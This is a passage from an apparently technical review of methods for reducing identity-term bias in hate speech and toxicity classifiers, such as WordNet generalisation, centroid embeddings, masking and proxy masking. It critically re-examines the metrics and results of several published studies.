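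The method works well when "He is a Sikh" becomes "he is a follower" or "he is a person", since both are true. One step further, he becomes a "cause", because WordNet counts people as causal agents. The *causal agency • causal agent • cause* entry on wordnet.dk defines that synset as "any entity that produces an effect". The definition is reasonable, but a classifier will mostly have seen "cause" in sentences about something else.

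"Straight" wrongly becomes "homosexual" as early as level 0. HyperDic's entry for *straight* has 21 senses, three of them nouns: a heterosexual person, a poker hand and a stretch of road. "Homosexual" is not a synonym or a broader category for any of these. The program may have taken it from the definition of one of the adjectives, "not homosexual", but the researchers don't explain the replacement. It turns statements about straight people into statements about gay people. By the estimate from Dixon's data, about 38% of the Wikipedia comments containing "homosexual" are toxic, so "straight" could acquire a stereotype it never had.

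The cause is clearer at level 3, where "straight" becomes "collection". In HyperDic, a straight is a kind of poker hand, a poker hand is a kind of hand, and a hand of cards is a kind of collection, which makes three steps. The program seems to have searched all the noun senses together without first identifying the one the writer meant.

The program may not have checked the part of speech either. WordNet doesn't arrange adjectives in a hierarchy, so the chain from "gay" to "person" must belong to the noun. In "I am a gay man", the word is an adjective. The program must either leave it unchanged, which preserves the stereotype, or use the noun's chain, which produces "I am a person man".

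The program replaces "queer" with a slur because of how WordNet defines the noun. Open English Wordnet (2024), a volunteer-maintained version, still defines it as an "offensive term for a homosexual man" and puts it in a synset with ten other terms, most of them slurs. Requiring replacements to be words already in use doesn't prevent this, since Wikipedia's abusive comments contain many slurs. A harmless comment by someone who describes themselves as queer then contains a slur but is still labelled harmless, which teaches the classifier that the slur is more acceptable than it is. If the program makes the same replacements in new comments, "queer" gets the slur's score.

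Starting at level 2 avoids this particular accident, but offensive words are common in this part of WordNet. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) examined the WordNet synsets that ImageNet, a collection of photographs, uses to label people. Twelve graduate students judged 1,593 of these 2,832 synsets unsafe as labels. Labelling photographs of people calls for a stricter standard than using a word inside a comment, and the researchers call their results preliminary. Even so, anyone who uses WordNet to replace words should check the replacements by eye before training on them.

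Badjatiya and colleagues point out that "Muslim" needs two levels of generalisation, while "Hindu" needs three. The extra step seems to be "religionist", which ConceptNet's *hindoo* entry gives as the category above a Hindu. Open English Wordnet also lists a second noun sense of "Hindu", a native of India, so the search could lead to a category unrelated to religion.

No single starting level suits every word on the list. At level 3, "Hindu" becomes "person", "Muslim" becomes "cause", "gay" becomes "entity" and "deaf" becomes "abstraction". If the stereotype persists with "cause" but weakens with "person", the correction helps Hindus but not Muslims. Badjatiya and colleagues suggest adjusting the number of levels for each word in future work. Until then, writing the replacements by hand would be easy enough for a list of 50 words.

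The main problem with the automatic lists is that WordNet lacks many of the words on them. It covers everyday vocabulary but little slang, and it leaves out function words such as "my", which is near the top of one Twitter list. Spelling correction may fix "callin" and "tryin", but it can't do much with "lol", and it could turn "boi" into "boil" as easily as into "boy". Badjatiya and colleagues also mention that the Twitter data has a small vocabulary, so the tweets may not contain a suitable general word even when WordNet has one. The search then moves up to a vaguer word.

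### Averaging the neighbourhood

The fifth method, centroid embedding, generalises the numbers instead of the words. The program notes the part of speech of a listed word and finds the nearest words in the embedding that have the same part of speech. It then replaces the word with a placeholder whose embedding is the average of the whole set:

$$c(w) = \frac{1}{K+1}\left(v_w + \sum_{u \in N_K(w)} v_u\right)$$

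Here $v_w$ is the embedding of the word $w$, and $N_K(w)$ is the set of its K nearest neighbours with the same part of speech. The part-of-speech condition would probably rule out "Britain" and "England" as neighbours of the adjective "British".

Averaging brings similar words closer together. If K is 2 and "British", "American" and "Australian" are one another's nearest neighbours, all three have the same average and the classifier can't tell them apart. If two words share only some of their neighbours, their averages are closer together than the words were but remain distinct. The method needs no dictionary, so it can handle "gimme" or "lovin" as long as GloVe contains them. It is also more predictable than picking a neighbour at random, because a word's opposite among the neighbours only shifts the average a little and never replaces the word.

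However, if people also use a word's neighbours mostly in abuse, the average stays in the same region of the embedding space, and the classifier can relearn the stereotype there.

The published results also give reason to doubt that the program worked as described. After this replacement, the words on the hand-made list had a $PB_{mean}$ of 0.0000, meaning they all got practically the same score. Badjatiya and colleagues attribute the unexpectedly low values to most of the words being nouns. But the list ranges from religions to disabilities, so its words should produce many different averages and at least slightly different scores. The result makes more sense if the program used one placeholder for all the nouns, or for the whole list. In that case, the method was much closer to grammatical tagging than its description suggests.

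### What happens to new comments

A classifier trained on "he is a NOUN" may have had no training examples containing the word "Sikh". The operator therefore has to run the same replacement on every new comment before scoring it. Otherwise the score depends on how the classifier handles unfamiliar words. If it drops them, "I hate gay people" becomes "I hate people". If it looks up their general-purpose embeddings, it will treat "gay" much like the nearest words in its training data, including any stereotypes it learned about them.

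Badjatiya and colleagues evidently replaced the words in their tests too. After grammatical tagging, the words on the hand-made list still didn't all get the same score, which the researchers say is because the tagger marks words like "gay" as adjectives. This explanation works only if the program replaced each test word with a tag before scoring it. If so, Pinned Bias measures the tag's score and can't show how the classifier would treat a word missing from the list, or a variant spelling such as "muslimz" that the program failed to replace.

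The operator also has to keep using the same list, tagger version, WordNet version, starting level and training vocabulary for the replacement. An update that makes spaCy tag a word differently would change people's scores even if the classifier stayed the same. Where WordNet has several replacements for a word, the program should choose one at random and store it for reuse.

Unlike the other methods, replacing words with random neighbours lets the operator score new comments unchanged, because some occurrences of each word stay in the training data and the classifier is still trained on them. If the operator does replace words in new comments at random, the same comment can pass once and be flagged the next time.

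### What the classifier can no longer see

Sometimes the target is the only thing that makes a sentence hateful. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the pair "I hate women" and "I hate pizza". If both nouns were on the list, the five methods would treat them like this:

| Method | "women" becomes | "pizza" becomes | Can the classifier tell them apart? |
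|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tag | NOUN | NOUN | No |
| Named-entity tag | no change | no change | Yes, but any stereotype stays |
| Random neighbour | itself or a similar word | itself or a similar word | Usually |
| WordNet, low level | a word for people | a word for food | Yes |
| WordNet, top level | entity | entity | No |
| Centroid embedding | an average of similar words | an average of similar words | Yes, if each word has its own average |

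The automatic lists mix words for people with words for other things. The top ten from the single-word test on Wikipedia included "jew", "kitten" and "snake". Replacing these words with grammatical tags turns "I can't stand that snake" and "I can't stand that Jew" into the same sentence. If someone calls a Jew a snake, the tags replace both words, so the comparison that made it an insult is lost.

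Using general words that distinguish people from objects is not enough either, because definitions of hate speech protect only some groups. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) reprints a HateCheck test case, "Artists are parasites to our society", with the label "non-hateful", since artists aren't a protected group. The same sentence about Muslims would be hateful. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) has a similar case, "Death to all capitalists".

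A WordNet replacement that turns both "artists" and "Muslims" into "person" removes the distinction between protected and unprotected groups. The entity tag NORP has a similar problem because it covers both religious and political groups, and most definitions of hate speech protect religious groups but not political ones. A tag works better if someone has restricted the list of terms it replaces to protected groups, because it then shows that the sentence concerns a protected group without showing which one.

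Even a more general word can lose the meaning that makes a sentence hateful. *Towards Identification, Classification and Analysis of Hate Speech on Social Media* (Badjatiya, 2019), the thesis that grew out of this research, gives "Only whites should have rights" as an example of a hostile sentence made of neutral words. If "people" replaced "whites", most readers would accept the sentence. It would still be labelled hateful in the training data, so the classifier would wrongly learn to associate "people", "only" or "rights" with hate. The same thing happens if "women" becomes "people" in "I really can't stand women like you". The new sentence would naturally read as dislike of one individual, which is how Hy4 had misread the original.

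Losing the name of the group matters less for toxicity than for hate speech. It is rude to call anyone a parasite, so a toxicity label can often stay correct without the group's name, while a hate speech label often depends on it. Removing the name can take away useful context in both tasks. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) reports that merging all identity terms into one token lowered a toxicity classifier's performance on ordinary comments.

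## What the replacement experiments found

To test the five replacement methods, Badjatiya and colleagues trained convolutional networks on edited copies of the Wikipedia comments and the Davidson tweets. They ran one of the methods, WordNet, with six starting levels, so there were ten ways of editing the text in total. They chose the words to replace using the hand-made list of identity terms, skewed occurrence or the single-word test. For comparison, they also trained networks on the unedited text and, for Wikipedia, on text with extra harmless examples of the identity terms, the correction Dixon's group had proposed.

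They conclude that generalising the text improves performance, because the classifier has to learn from broader content. But their tables contain only averages over ten training runs, with no standard deviations or confidence intervals.

### Results on template sentences

The best evidence for their conclusion comes from Wiki Madlibs, the template sentences that Dixon's group wrote. A good classifier has a high ROC-AUC and a low Pinned AUC equality difference, which measures how unevenly it treats the identity terms.

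| Training text | ROC-AUC | Pinned AUC equality difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.948 | 2.785 |
| Harmless text added | 0.957 | 1.699 |
| Part-of-speech tags | 0.958 | 1.053 |
| Centroid embeddings | 0.971 | 0.629 |
| Random neighbours | 0.910 | 3.480 |

Centroid embeddings did best on both measures. They removed 77% of the equality difference, compared with 62% for part-of-speech tags and 39% for added text. A harmless sentence outscored a toxic one in 5.2% of pairs before the correction and in 2.9% after it.

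Some of these gaps are probably too large to be noise. If ROC-AUC varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two ten-run averages would have a standard error of $0.01 \times \sqrt{2/10} \approx 0.0045$. The gain from centroids would then be about five standard errors, the loss from random neighbours more than eight, and the gain from part-of-speech tags just over two. The 0.001 lead of part-of-speech tags over added text would be indistinguishable from noise. The centroid result is also the best of several variants, so chance may have inflated it slightly.

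Replacing words with random neighbours made the classifier worse than no correction. The neighbours of an identity term are probably often other identity terms, so the classifier may have come to associate some of the hostility in comments about gay people with other groups.

The uncorrected classifier's equality difference of 2.785 is probably a sum over the ten runs, which is how Dixon's group seems to have reported false positives. If so, the average gap per term is about 0.006 for the uncorrected classifier and 0.001 with centroids. If 2.785 came from a single run, the average gap across about 50 terms would be 0.056, which is barely possible. A quarter of the pairs behind each Pinned AUC come entirely from the general sample, whose ROC-AUC is 0.948, so no term can score above about 0.987, which is only 0.039 above the overall figure. To reach an average gap of 0.056, many terms would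 have to score far below the overall figure, and their low scores would also lower that figure.

### How a shared tag guarantees a good result

Part of this improvement would have appeared even if the new classifiers had learned nothing better about toxicity. Suppose one tag replaces every identity term, in the training text and in the test sentences. Wiki Madlibs puts every term into the same templates, so the test sentences for "gay", "muslim" and "canadian" become identical. Call this common set of sentences $M$. The whole test set now consists of many copies of $M$, and copying a set doesn't change its ROC-AUC. For every term $t$,

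$$|\text{AUC} - \text{Pinned AUC}_t| = |\text{AUC}(M) - \text{AUC}(M)| = 0$$

apart from small differences due to random sampling. The sum is zero however bad the classifier is. A classifier that couldn't tell the toxic templates from the harmless ones at all would get the same perfect result.

Part-of-speech tags come close to this situation but don't quite reach it, because spaCy may mark "Muslim" as a proper noun in a template where it marks "gay" as an adjective. Centroids should in principle preserve more differences between terms than tags do, yet they left a smaller equality difference. That makes sense if the program gave all the terms the same placeholder, which the Pinned Bias results also suggest. In that case, sampling error alone could account for the remaining 0.629, since a rough estimate of the random variation in Pinned AUC, added up over 50 terms and ten runs, is about that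 size.

The higher ROC-AUC is not independent evidence either. Every sentence in Wiki Madlibs contains an identity term, and many of a stereotyping classifier's mistakes are in ranking sentences with different terms. For example, it may score a harmless sentence with "homosexual" above a toxic one with "canadian". Perspective's first version had this fault with "homosexual". Replacing every identity term with the same tag removes the differences between terms, so ROC-AUC rises to roughly the level the classifier had already reached on sentences with the same term. On ordinary comments, which mostly contain no identity term, overall ROC-AUC hardly changed.

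The correction is still useful if an operator also replaces the words in new comments, because people who write "gay" and people who write "canadian" then get equal treatment. But the replacement rule guarantees that equality, so a low equality difference can't show whether the shared treatment is any good.

Pinned Bias has the same problem in a purer form, because a shared tag turns all the one-word texts into the same text. If the tag's score is $s$, every word on the list scores $s$:

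| Score of the shared tag | $PB_{mean}$ | $PB_{sym}$ | $PB_{asym}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

After tagging, $PB_{mean}$ is always zero, even if the classifier treats every listed word as near-certain hate. $PB_{asym}$ only counts scores above 0.5, so it is zero whenever the tag scores 0.5 or less. Without tagging, every word on the list would have to score 0.5 or less for $PB_{asym}$ to be zero, but with tagging the result depends on one score, or on a few if the list contains nouns, verbs and adjectives.

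Badjatiya and colleagues report such a zero for the Wikipedia words from the single-word test, a list headed by "pissed", "gotta" and "sexist". To help interpret it, the last two columns below give the words' average score, calculated from the two versions of Pinned Bias, and the share of texts in the dataset that count as hateful.

| Data and word list | Training text | $PB_{sym}$ | $PB_{asym}$ | Average score | Hateful share |
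|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, single-word test | Unchanged | 0.2101 | 0.0505 | 0.39 | 10% |
| Wikipedia, single-word test | Part-of-speech tags | 0.3656 | 0 | 0.13 | 10% |
| Twitter, skewed occurrence | Unchanged | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.94 | 83% |

On Wikipedia, the two versions of Pinned Bias moved in opposite directions, so the average score is more informative. By that measure, tagging improved how the classifier reacts to these words in isolation. In the uncorrected classifier, a listed word raised the odds of toxicity about sixfold compared with an average comment. After tagging, the tag that replaced it raised them by a factor of about 1.5.

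The tags also removed differences that the classifier needed. "Sexist" and "righteous" are both on this list and can both be adjectives. After tagging, the classifier can't treat one as an accusation and the other as praise, and Pinned Bias doesn't measure this loss.

*Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* replaced all identity terms with a single token, which ended up among neutral words in the classifier's embeddings. The paper gives this as the reason the token did so well on synthetic sentences, where it beat a method that left "gay" in the text. A shared token doesn't necessarily get a low toxicity score, because one that replaced only terms people use mostly in attacks would probably end up closer to toxic words.

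### More general words did not always help

On Twitter, bias rose when the replacements were more general. Badjatiya and colleagues used WordNet to replace words identified by skewed occurrence, such as "lol", "yo" and "my", and Pinned Bias was higher at starting level 5 than at level 0. If generalisation weakens stereotypes, bias should have fallen.

This is probably because very general words are rare in tweets, so they have too few other uses to weaken the stereotype. Suppose the listed words occur in 2,000 tweets, 1,880 of them hateful (94%). Suppose also that "guy" occurs in 1,000 other tweets, 800 of them hateful, and "entity" in only 10, 5 of them hateful.

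| Replacement | Tweets after replacement | Hateful | Hateful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "guy" | 3,000 | 2,680 | 89% |
| "entity" | 2,010 | 1,885 | 94% |

"Entity" had the lower hateful share before the replacement, but it was so rare that it takes on the stereotype of the words it replaces, as a newly invented tag would. Starting at a high level also replaces more of the listed words with the same few words. The number of levels therefore matters less than how often people already use the replacement word.

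The Twitter data limited how far any method could reduce $PB_{asym}$. Because 83% of its tweets are hateful, an uninformative word should score 0.83, for a $PB_{asym}$ of 0.33. The uncorrected figure was 0.437, so a perfect correction could remove only about a quarter of it. To get closer to zero, the classifier would have to score these words lower than the data justifies. Lower scores might be desirable, since ordinary Twitter isn't 83% hateful, but the right way to get them is to correct the mix of tweets.

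The list from the single-word test gives another reason to doubt the Twitter results. The uncorrected classifier gave its words an average score of about 0.76, which made them slight evidence of harmlessness compared with an average tweet. A correction that lowers their scores reduces Pinned Bias without removing any stereotype that the training data created.

The claim that replacement reduced bias on these lists depends on Pinned Bias alone, because Wiki Madlibs, the other measure, has no templates for these words.

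### Bias shift in a transformer

Garg and colleagues suspected that replacing a word passes its stereotype on to the new word. They compared bias to energy, which changes form but never disappears, and objected that the 2019 study measured bias on the original words without checking the replacements.

The objection is only partly fair. The 2019 program seems to have replaced the test words before scoring them, in which case it reported the replacements' scores. But nobody had checked how it scored comments that contained the general word from the start. "Some people are late" might score higher because the classifier had learned to associate "people" with the hate speech in which it replaced "muslim".

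For their case study, Garg's group used BERTweet, a transformer language model trained on tweets. They trained one classifier on the original Waseem and Hovy collection and another on the same collection after replacing 21 words through WordNet at level 3.

| Replacement | Number of words replaced | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| being | 10 | "woman", "muslim", "child", "terrorist" |
| someone | 5 | "liar", "feminist", "god" |
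| state | 6 | "hatred", "hate", "freedom" |

Then they measured Pinned Bias on both sets of words:

| Words tested | Original tweets | Generalised tweets |
|---|---|---|
| The 21 original words | 0.027 | 0 |
| The 3 replacements | 0.002 | 0.016 |

The bias on the original words disappeared, but the bias on the replacements became eight times as large. Garg and colleagues take this as evidence that the bias had shifted to the replacements, and they expect the other replacement methods to have the same problem.

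The direction of the change supports their claim, but the amounts are tiny. They don't say which version of Pinned Bias they used. It was probably $PB_{asym}$, the version they use as an example when defining the measure. If so, the 21 original words had a total excess above 0.5 of 21 × 0.027 ≈ 0.57. One word can contribute at most 0.5, so at least two words scored above 0.5, and there may have been only two. The three replacements had a total excess of 3 × 0.016 ≈ 0.05, which a single replacement with a score of 0.55 would account for.

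Measured this way, more than nine tenths of the bias vanished, which is hard to reconcile with the energy comparison. The result looks worse if the operator also replaces words in new comments, because "muslim" then gets the score of "being". If "being" has the entire excess, it passes it on to ten of the 21 words, and their average becomes

$$\frac{10 \times 0.048}{21} \approx 0.023$$

which is not far below the original 0.027. If "someone" has it all, the average is 0.011. The correction would then have removed somewhere between 15% and 60% of the bias that people who use the original words experience.

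Garg's group evidently didn't replace the test words. If they had, each original word would have received its replacement's score, and the average couldn't be zero while a replacement still scored above 0.5. So their classifier scored "muslim" and "woman" without having seen either word in its labelled tweets. The zero shows only that BERTweet's general knowledge of English didn't push these words above 0.5 when they were scored alone, not how the classifier treats them in sentences. Ghosh's group deleted every training comment that contained a suspect word, but their classifier, also built on a pretrained language model, stayed biased in real text.

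The replacements are another reason for caution. "Woman", "child" and "terrorist" all become "being", so the classifier can no longer tell an accusation of terrorism from a reference to a child. WordNet treats the noun "hate" as an emotion and emotions as states, so "hate" becomes "state". If the program also replaced the verb, "I hate that woman" became "I state that being" and was still labelled sexist. Some of the 21 words, including "hatred" and "liar", may be fair evidence of hostility, and hiding them could easily make the classifier miss more hate. The case study has no accuracy figures that would show whether this happened, although the same survey gives error rates and F1 scores for several other corrections that its authors reran.

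It also picks a different branch of WordNet from the 2019 study, which replaced "muslim" with "cause" at level 3. WordNet places "person" under both "being" and "cause", and the published rules allow either. Two teams can therefore apply the same method at the same level and train on different text.

### Diluting the replacement

Garg and colleagues propose generalising first and then adding harmless text. Random tweets about Muslims may often be hostile, so adding them could strengthen the stereotype. Random tweets containing "being" should be toxic much less often. Suppose "being" has replaced words in 1,000 tweets, 400 of them hateful, and the researchers add 3,000 random tweets that contain it. If 3% of those are abusive, the highest share that Founta's group estimated for Twitter, the hateful share falls from 40% to about 12%.

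Nobody seems to have tested this, and "being" is a poor word to test it with because it is a verb in most tweets, as in "stop being late". A transformer processes each word in context, so it can learn that the verb is harmless while still associating the noun with hate speech. In that case, the added tweets don't help Muslims. If the classifier doesn't separate the two uses, it learns that "being" is harmless everywhere, including in attacks. The added tweets also bring in other words, which is the objection Badjatiya and colleagues raised against adding text.

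"Person" or "people" would fit more sentences, but these words aren't always neutral. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) ranked words and parts of words by how strongly they indicated hate speech in data from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. In the combined ranking, "women" was seventh and "people" eighth. They classify "people" as a spurious signal unrelated to any particular group. On data like theirs, replacing "women" with "people" would swap one stereotyped word for another that ranks almost as high.

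Their ranking suggests calculating the hateful share of every candidate replacement before using it. WordNet's hierarchy can't supply this figure because it records what words mean, not how often they appear in hateful text.

### Later tests on newer classifiers

No known published study repeats the full 2019 comparison on transformers or large language models. The case study with BERTweet repeats one of the ten variants on a different dataset. The closest other tests replace identity terms with a placeholder, without using a lexical database.

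Muti, Fernicola and Barrón-Cedeño (2023), in *UniBoe's at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, tried this in a competition on detecting sexism. They took 14,000 labelled training posts from Reddit and Gab, about a quarter of them sexist, and replaced words such as "woman", "girls" and "female" with one placeholder for the singular and another for the plural. They trained a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that others had already trained to detect hate speech. Then they tested it on 2,000 posts with the words left unchanged.

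The classifier made fewer false positives and more false negatives. Its macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for sexist and other posts, fell from 0.845 to 0.840. Fewer than ten extra misses could cause a drop of that size, so overall performance was nearly unchanged. Muti and colleagues considered the result unsatisfactory and dropped the method.

They explain the extra misses by saying that a classifier would probably recognise "I hate women" but not "I hate THEM". This can't be the direct cause, since the test posts contained the real words. The classifier probably learned to associate sexism with the placeholders, and that association didn't carry over to "women" in the test posts. Replacing the words in the test posts too might have recovered some of the missed posts, but it might also have brought back some of the false positives.

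The choice of model also makes the test less clean, because the model had already been trained on a collection of hate speech against immigrants and women, with the words intact. It could therefore have already learned a stereotype about "women", which editing the new training posts would not erase. The 2019 networks started from general word embeddings and had no earlier training on hate speech. Anyone who repeats the experiment on a pretrained model has to find out which associations come from the labelled text and which the model already had.

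Ramponi and Tonelli tested BERT on platforms other than the one that supplied its training data. Masking identity terms substantially reduced false positives on texts that mentioned the groups they name, but it also made the classifier less reliable at detecting hate speech on the new platforms. The sexism experiment found a trade-off in the same direction. Ramponi and Tonelli used datasets collected without keyword searches, so the trade-off is less likely to reflect only the odd composition of the Davidson tweets or the Waseem and Hovy collection.

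A large language model that classifies texts from a written instruction may have no labelled training text to edit, but an operator could still generalise each comment before the model sees it. Testing this would require different measures from those used in 2019. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found that the verdict depended on the group in 10.5% of hateful templates for Hy4 and 6.2% for DeepSeek. If the operator replaced all seven group names with one word, each model would receive the same sentence every time, and both figures would fall to zero as long as the models answered consistently. Hy4 could reach zero while missing hateful sentences about every group as often as it now misses those about women.

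## Masking, dropping and swapping the words

A program can hide a word without working out its category. It can mask the word by replacing every word on a list with the same meaningless token, delete it, or hide it in only some of the training texts. It can also keep the word and add copies of the text that name a different group. None of these methods requires a lexical database, and researchers have tested several of them on transformers.

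### One token for every group

Garg, Perot and colleagues call masking "blindness". They replaced identity terms with the token IDENTITY, so the classifier's input showed that a comment named a group but not which one. They trained convolutional networks on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, ten times for each method, and measured bias mainly on comments from another forum. They masked 35 of Dixon's identity terms and held back 12 to test the effect on words that weren't on the list.

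Masking hardly affected overall performance. ROC-AUC was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method tested, including no correction. On harmless forum comments, the counterfactual gap for the masked terms fell from 0.140 to zero. For the held-back terms, it fell only from 0.091 to 0.090.

An incomplete list can also widen differences between groups. One list included "Jewish" but not "Christian". After masking, the score for "Some people are Jewish" rose from 0.28 to 0.61 and the score for "Some people are Christian" rose from 0.04 to 0.16, so the gap grew from 0.24 to 0.45.

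Masking reduced the average difference between two terms' false positive rates from 0.084 to 0.039, but raised the average difference between their false negative rates from 0.082 to 0.114. The classifier also missed more of the toxic comments that named a group. Masked terms are identical in the classifier's input, so any remaining differences between them must come from the rest of the comment.

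### Masking against deletion on four platforms

Ramponi and Tonelli compared masking with deletion in 2022. They took the top 200 words and word pieces from their combined ranking for Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront. Two annotators sorted these into real evidence of hate (such as slurs and "kill"), neutral names for groups (such as "muslims") and irrelevant words (such as "country"). Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after they discussed the disputed cases.

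The researchers then hid only the neutral group names and left the slurs in place. They fine-tuned BERT on each platform's posts in turn and tested it on all four platforms, without changing the test posts. These are the averages of their results, in percent, with false positive rates for harmless posts that contain a group name:

| Group names in the training posts | F1, same platform | False positives, same platform | F1, other platforms | False positives, other platforms |
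|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.6 | 17.4 | 64.0 | 23.6 |
| Deleted | 72.0 | 13.3 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| Masked | 72.3 | 9.1 | 62.0 | 11.8 |

Masking roughly halved the false positives, and it reduced them in all 16 combinations of training and test platform. Deletion reduced them less, and increased them in two combinations. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that deleting a word shifts its association with hate onto the words around it. A mask token can absorb the association instead, and the token never appears in a real post. Masking only the training text differs from blindness, where the operator also masks new comments and every group gets the token's score.

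F1 fell by one or two points on average, but sometimes by much more. For the classifier trained on Reddit, it dropped from 69.6 to 63.5 on Stormfront, where the words most associated with hate are mainly about race. F1 and false positives both fell, so the classifiers almost certainly missed more hate speech. Masking irrelevant words such as "country" had no consistent effect.

### Community names in HateXplain

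In *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022) tried a similar correction and concluded that it removed bias, but their own figures mostly indicate the opposite.

HateXplain is a collection of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Its annotators also marked the community each post targets and the words that justify the label. Mehra and colleagues trained BERT to predict the label and to attend to the marked words. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second task counts. They then masked the names of targeted communities in the training posts.

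| Training posts | Accuracy | ROC-AUC | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, $\lambda = 100$ | 0.689 | 0.851 | 0.761 | 0.713 | 0.792 |
| Masked, $\lambda = 100$ | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.730 | 0.703 | 0.803 |
| Unchanged, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.686 | 0.841 | 0.788 | 0.705 | 0.799 |
| Masked, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.670 | 0.840 | 0.675 | 0.655 | 0.788 |

BPSN AUC, which falls when harmless posts about a group score too high, was lower after masking in both settings. The drop from 0.713 to 0.703 could be noise, but the drop in subgroup AUC from 0.788 to 0.675 in the other setting probably isn't. The researchers support their conclusion with a count of errors by community. Masking reduced errors on posts about African people and women, but not on posts about Jewish people.

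Mehra and colleagues offer a good explanation for the worse scores. Without the group's name, a call to "get rid of" Muslims looks the same as a call to get rid of mosquitoes, so the classifier may learn that the phrase itself is hateful. Their choice of words may also have lowered the scores. Their example of a community word that misleads the classifier is a racial slur in rap lyrics, and Ramponi and Tonelli deliberately kept slurs.

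### Word dropout

Word dropout hides words during training so that the classifier can't depend on them. *Reducing Unintended Identity Bias in Russian Hate Speech Detection* (2020) describes a version called identity dropout, which replaces each identity term with an "unknown word" token half the time. The classifier must then learn to label some comments without the term. Among the comments that still contain the term, the share that are toxic stays about the same, as it does when a program replaces words with random neighbours.

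Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, found that even masking a term every time it appears in the training text can fail to reduce false positives. They fine-tuned BERT on Dixon's Wikipedia comments, with five training runs per method, and tested it on template sentences and real comments. Without correction, it flagged nearly every harmless template sentence that contained "gay" or "homosexual". They then replaced all the identity terms in the training comments with BERT's mask token. The new classifiers had never seen a labelled comment with the word "gay", but their false positive rate for it was no lower.

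The researchers blame proxies, which are words that often occur alongside an identity term. In these comments, the proxies for "gay" include slurs, "sucks", "homophobia" and "lesbian". BERT learned English by guessing hidden words from their context, so it had probably linked "gay" to many of these words before it saw any labels. When BERT then learns that the proxies are toxic, it can give "gay" a higher score too. This may also be why Ghosh's classifier stayed biased when trained without any comments that contained a suspect word. Panda and colleagues cite earlier research which found that hiding identity terms does work for models without such pretraining.

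Their method, D-BIAS, hides the proxies along with the identity terms. For each word $w$ and identity term $a$, a program calculates

$$\text{nPMI}(w,a) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(w,a)}{p(w)\,p(a)}}{-\log p(w,a)}$$

where $p(w,a)$ is the share of comments, or of sentences, that contain both words. The value is 1 if the two words always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never meet. Suppose 480 of 96,000 comments contain "gay", 100 contain some other word, and 50 contain both. That is 100 times as many as chance would produce, and the value is 4.61 / 7.56 ≈ 0.61. The program masks the word everywhere if its highest value for any identity term reaches a threshold, which the researchers chose by accuracy on separate comments.

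| Words hidden during training | Accuracy, templates (%) | False positives, templates (%) | Accuracy, real comments (%) | False positives, real comments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.88 | 7.31 | 98.43 | 3.55 |
| Any word, with 30% probability | 96.04 | 7.72 | 98.39 | 4.87 |
| Identity terms | 95.80 | 7.69 | 98.44 | 3.44 |
| Identity terms and their proxies (D-BIAS) | 96.59 | 1.81 | 98.05 | 1.69 |

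The false positive rates are averages over 50 identity terms. "Gay" and "homosexual", both at 100%, contribute four percentage points, more than half of the uncorrected 7.31%. Neither random dropout nor hiding only the identity terms helped.

D-BIAS cut the false positive rate by more than 60% for both "homosexual" and "gay". The rate for "homosexual" fell to about 30%. For "gay", the paper gives 38% in one place and 18% in another. The 18% figure is more likely, because the paper also reports 83% accuracy on "gay" sentences. Half of these sentences are toxic, so a false positive rate of 38% would limit accuracy to 81%. If 18% is right, the corrected classifier missed about 16% of the toxic "gay" sentences, while the uncorrected one missed almost none.

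The problem was much smaller on real comments. The false positive rate for "homosexual" was 8.2% before correction and 3.5% with D-BIAS. However, average accuracy on comments that name a group fell from 90.7% to 89.8% even though there were fewer false positives, so the classifier probably missed more toxic comments here too. This may be because D-BIAS hides slurs and words such as "die", which are often real evidence of abuse.

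The slightly higher accuracy on templates may be noise. The numbers reported as variances are almost exactly 100 minus the corresponding accuracy, so they don't measure how much the training runs differed.

### How context can replace a hidden word

Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, gives a mathematical reason why a hidden word can leave its signal behind. Let $X_1$ be a misleading word, $X_2$ the rest of the sentence and $Y$ the label. A model trained to guess hidden words can estimate $\Pi = P(X_1 \mid X_2)$, the probability of each word that could fill the gap. If this estimate is perfect and the rest of the sentence is enough to settle the label, then

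$$I(\Pi;Y) \ge I(X_1;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The model's guess about the word is therefore at least as informative about the label as the word itself. Chiang also proves that learning from the guess can be at least as easy.

Chiang presents this as an advantage of pretraining, because a classifier that relies on the guess has to use the context, which contains the sentence's meaning. But it can also make masking less effective. If the context makes "gay" easy to guess, the classifier can still learn to treat that guess as a sign of toxicity. The proof doesn't cover every hateful sentence, though. For example, the context "I hate" doesn't determine the label if the next word could be "women" or "pizza".

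Panda's result still conflicts with Ramponi and Tonelli's, since both teams masked group names for BERT and only one saw a clear benefit. The word lists may be part of the reason. Ramponi and Tonelli took theirs from the hate speech data, and it includes plurals such as "jews" and "blacks". Dixon's list, which Panda's group used, has "christian" but not "christians", and "christians" turned up among the proxies for "catholic". The token used to replace the names seems a less likely reason, because Panda's group found that an underscore worked about as well as BERT's mask token. Nobody seems to have tested the two lists on the same data.

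### Swapping one group for another

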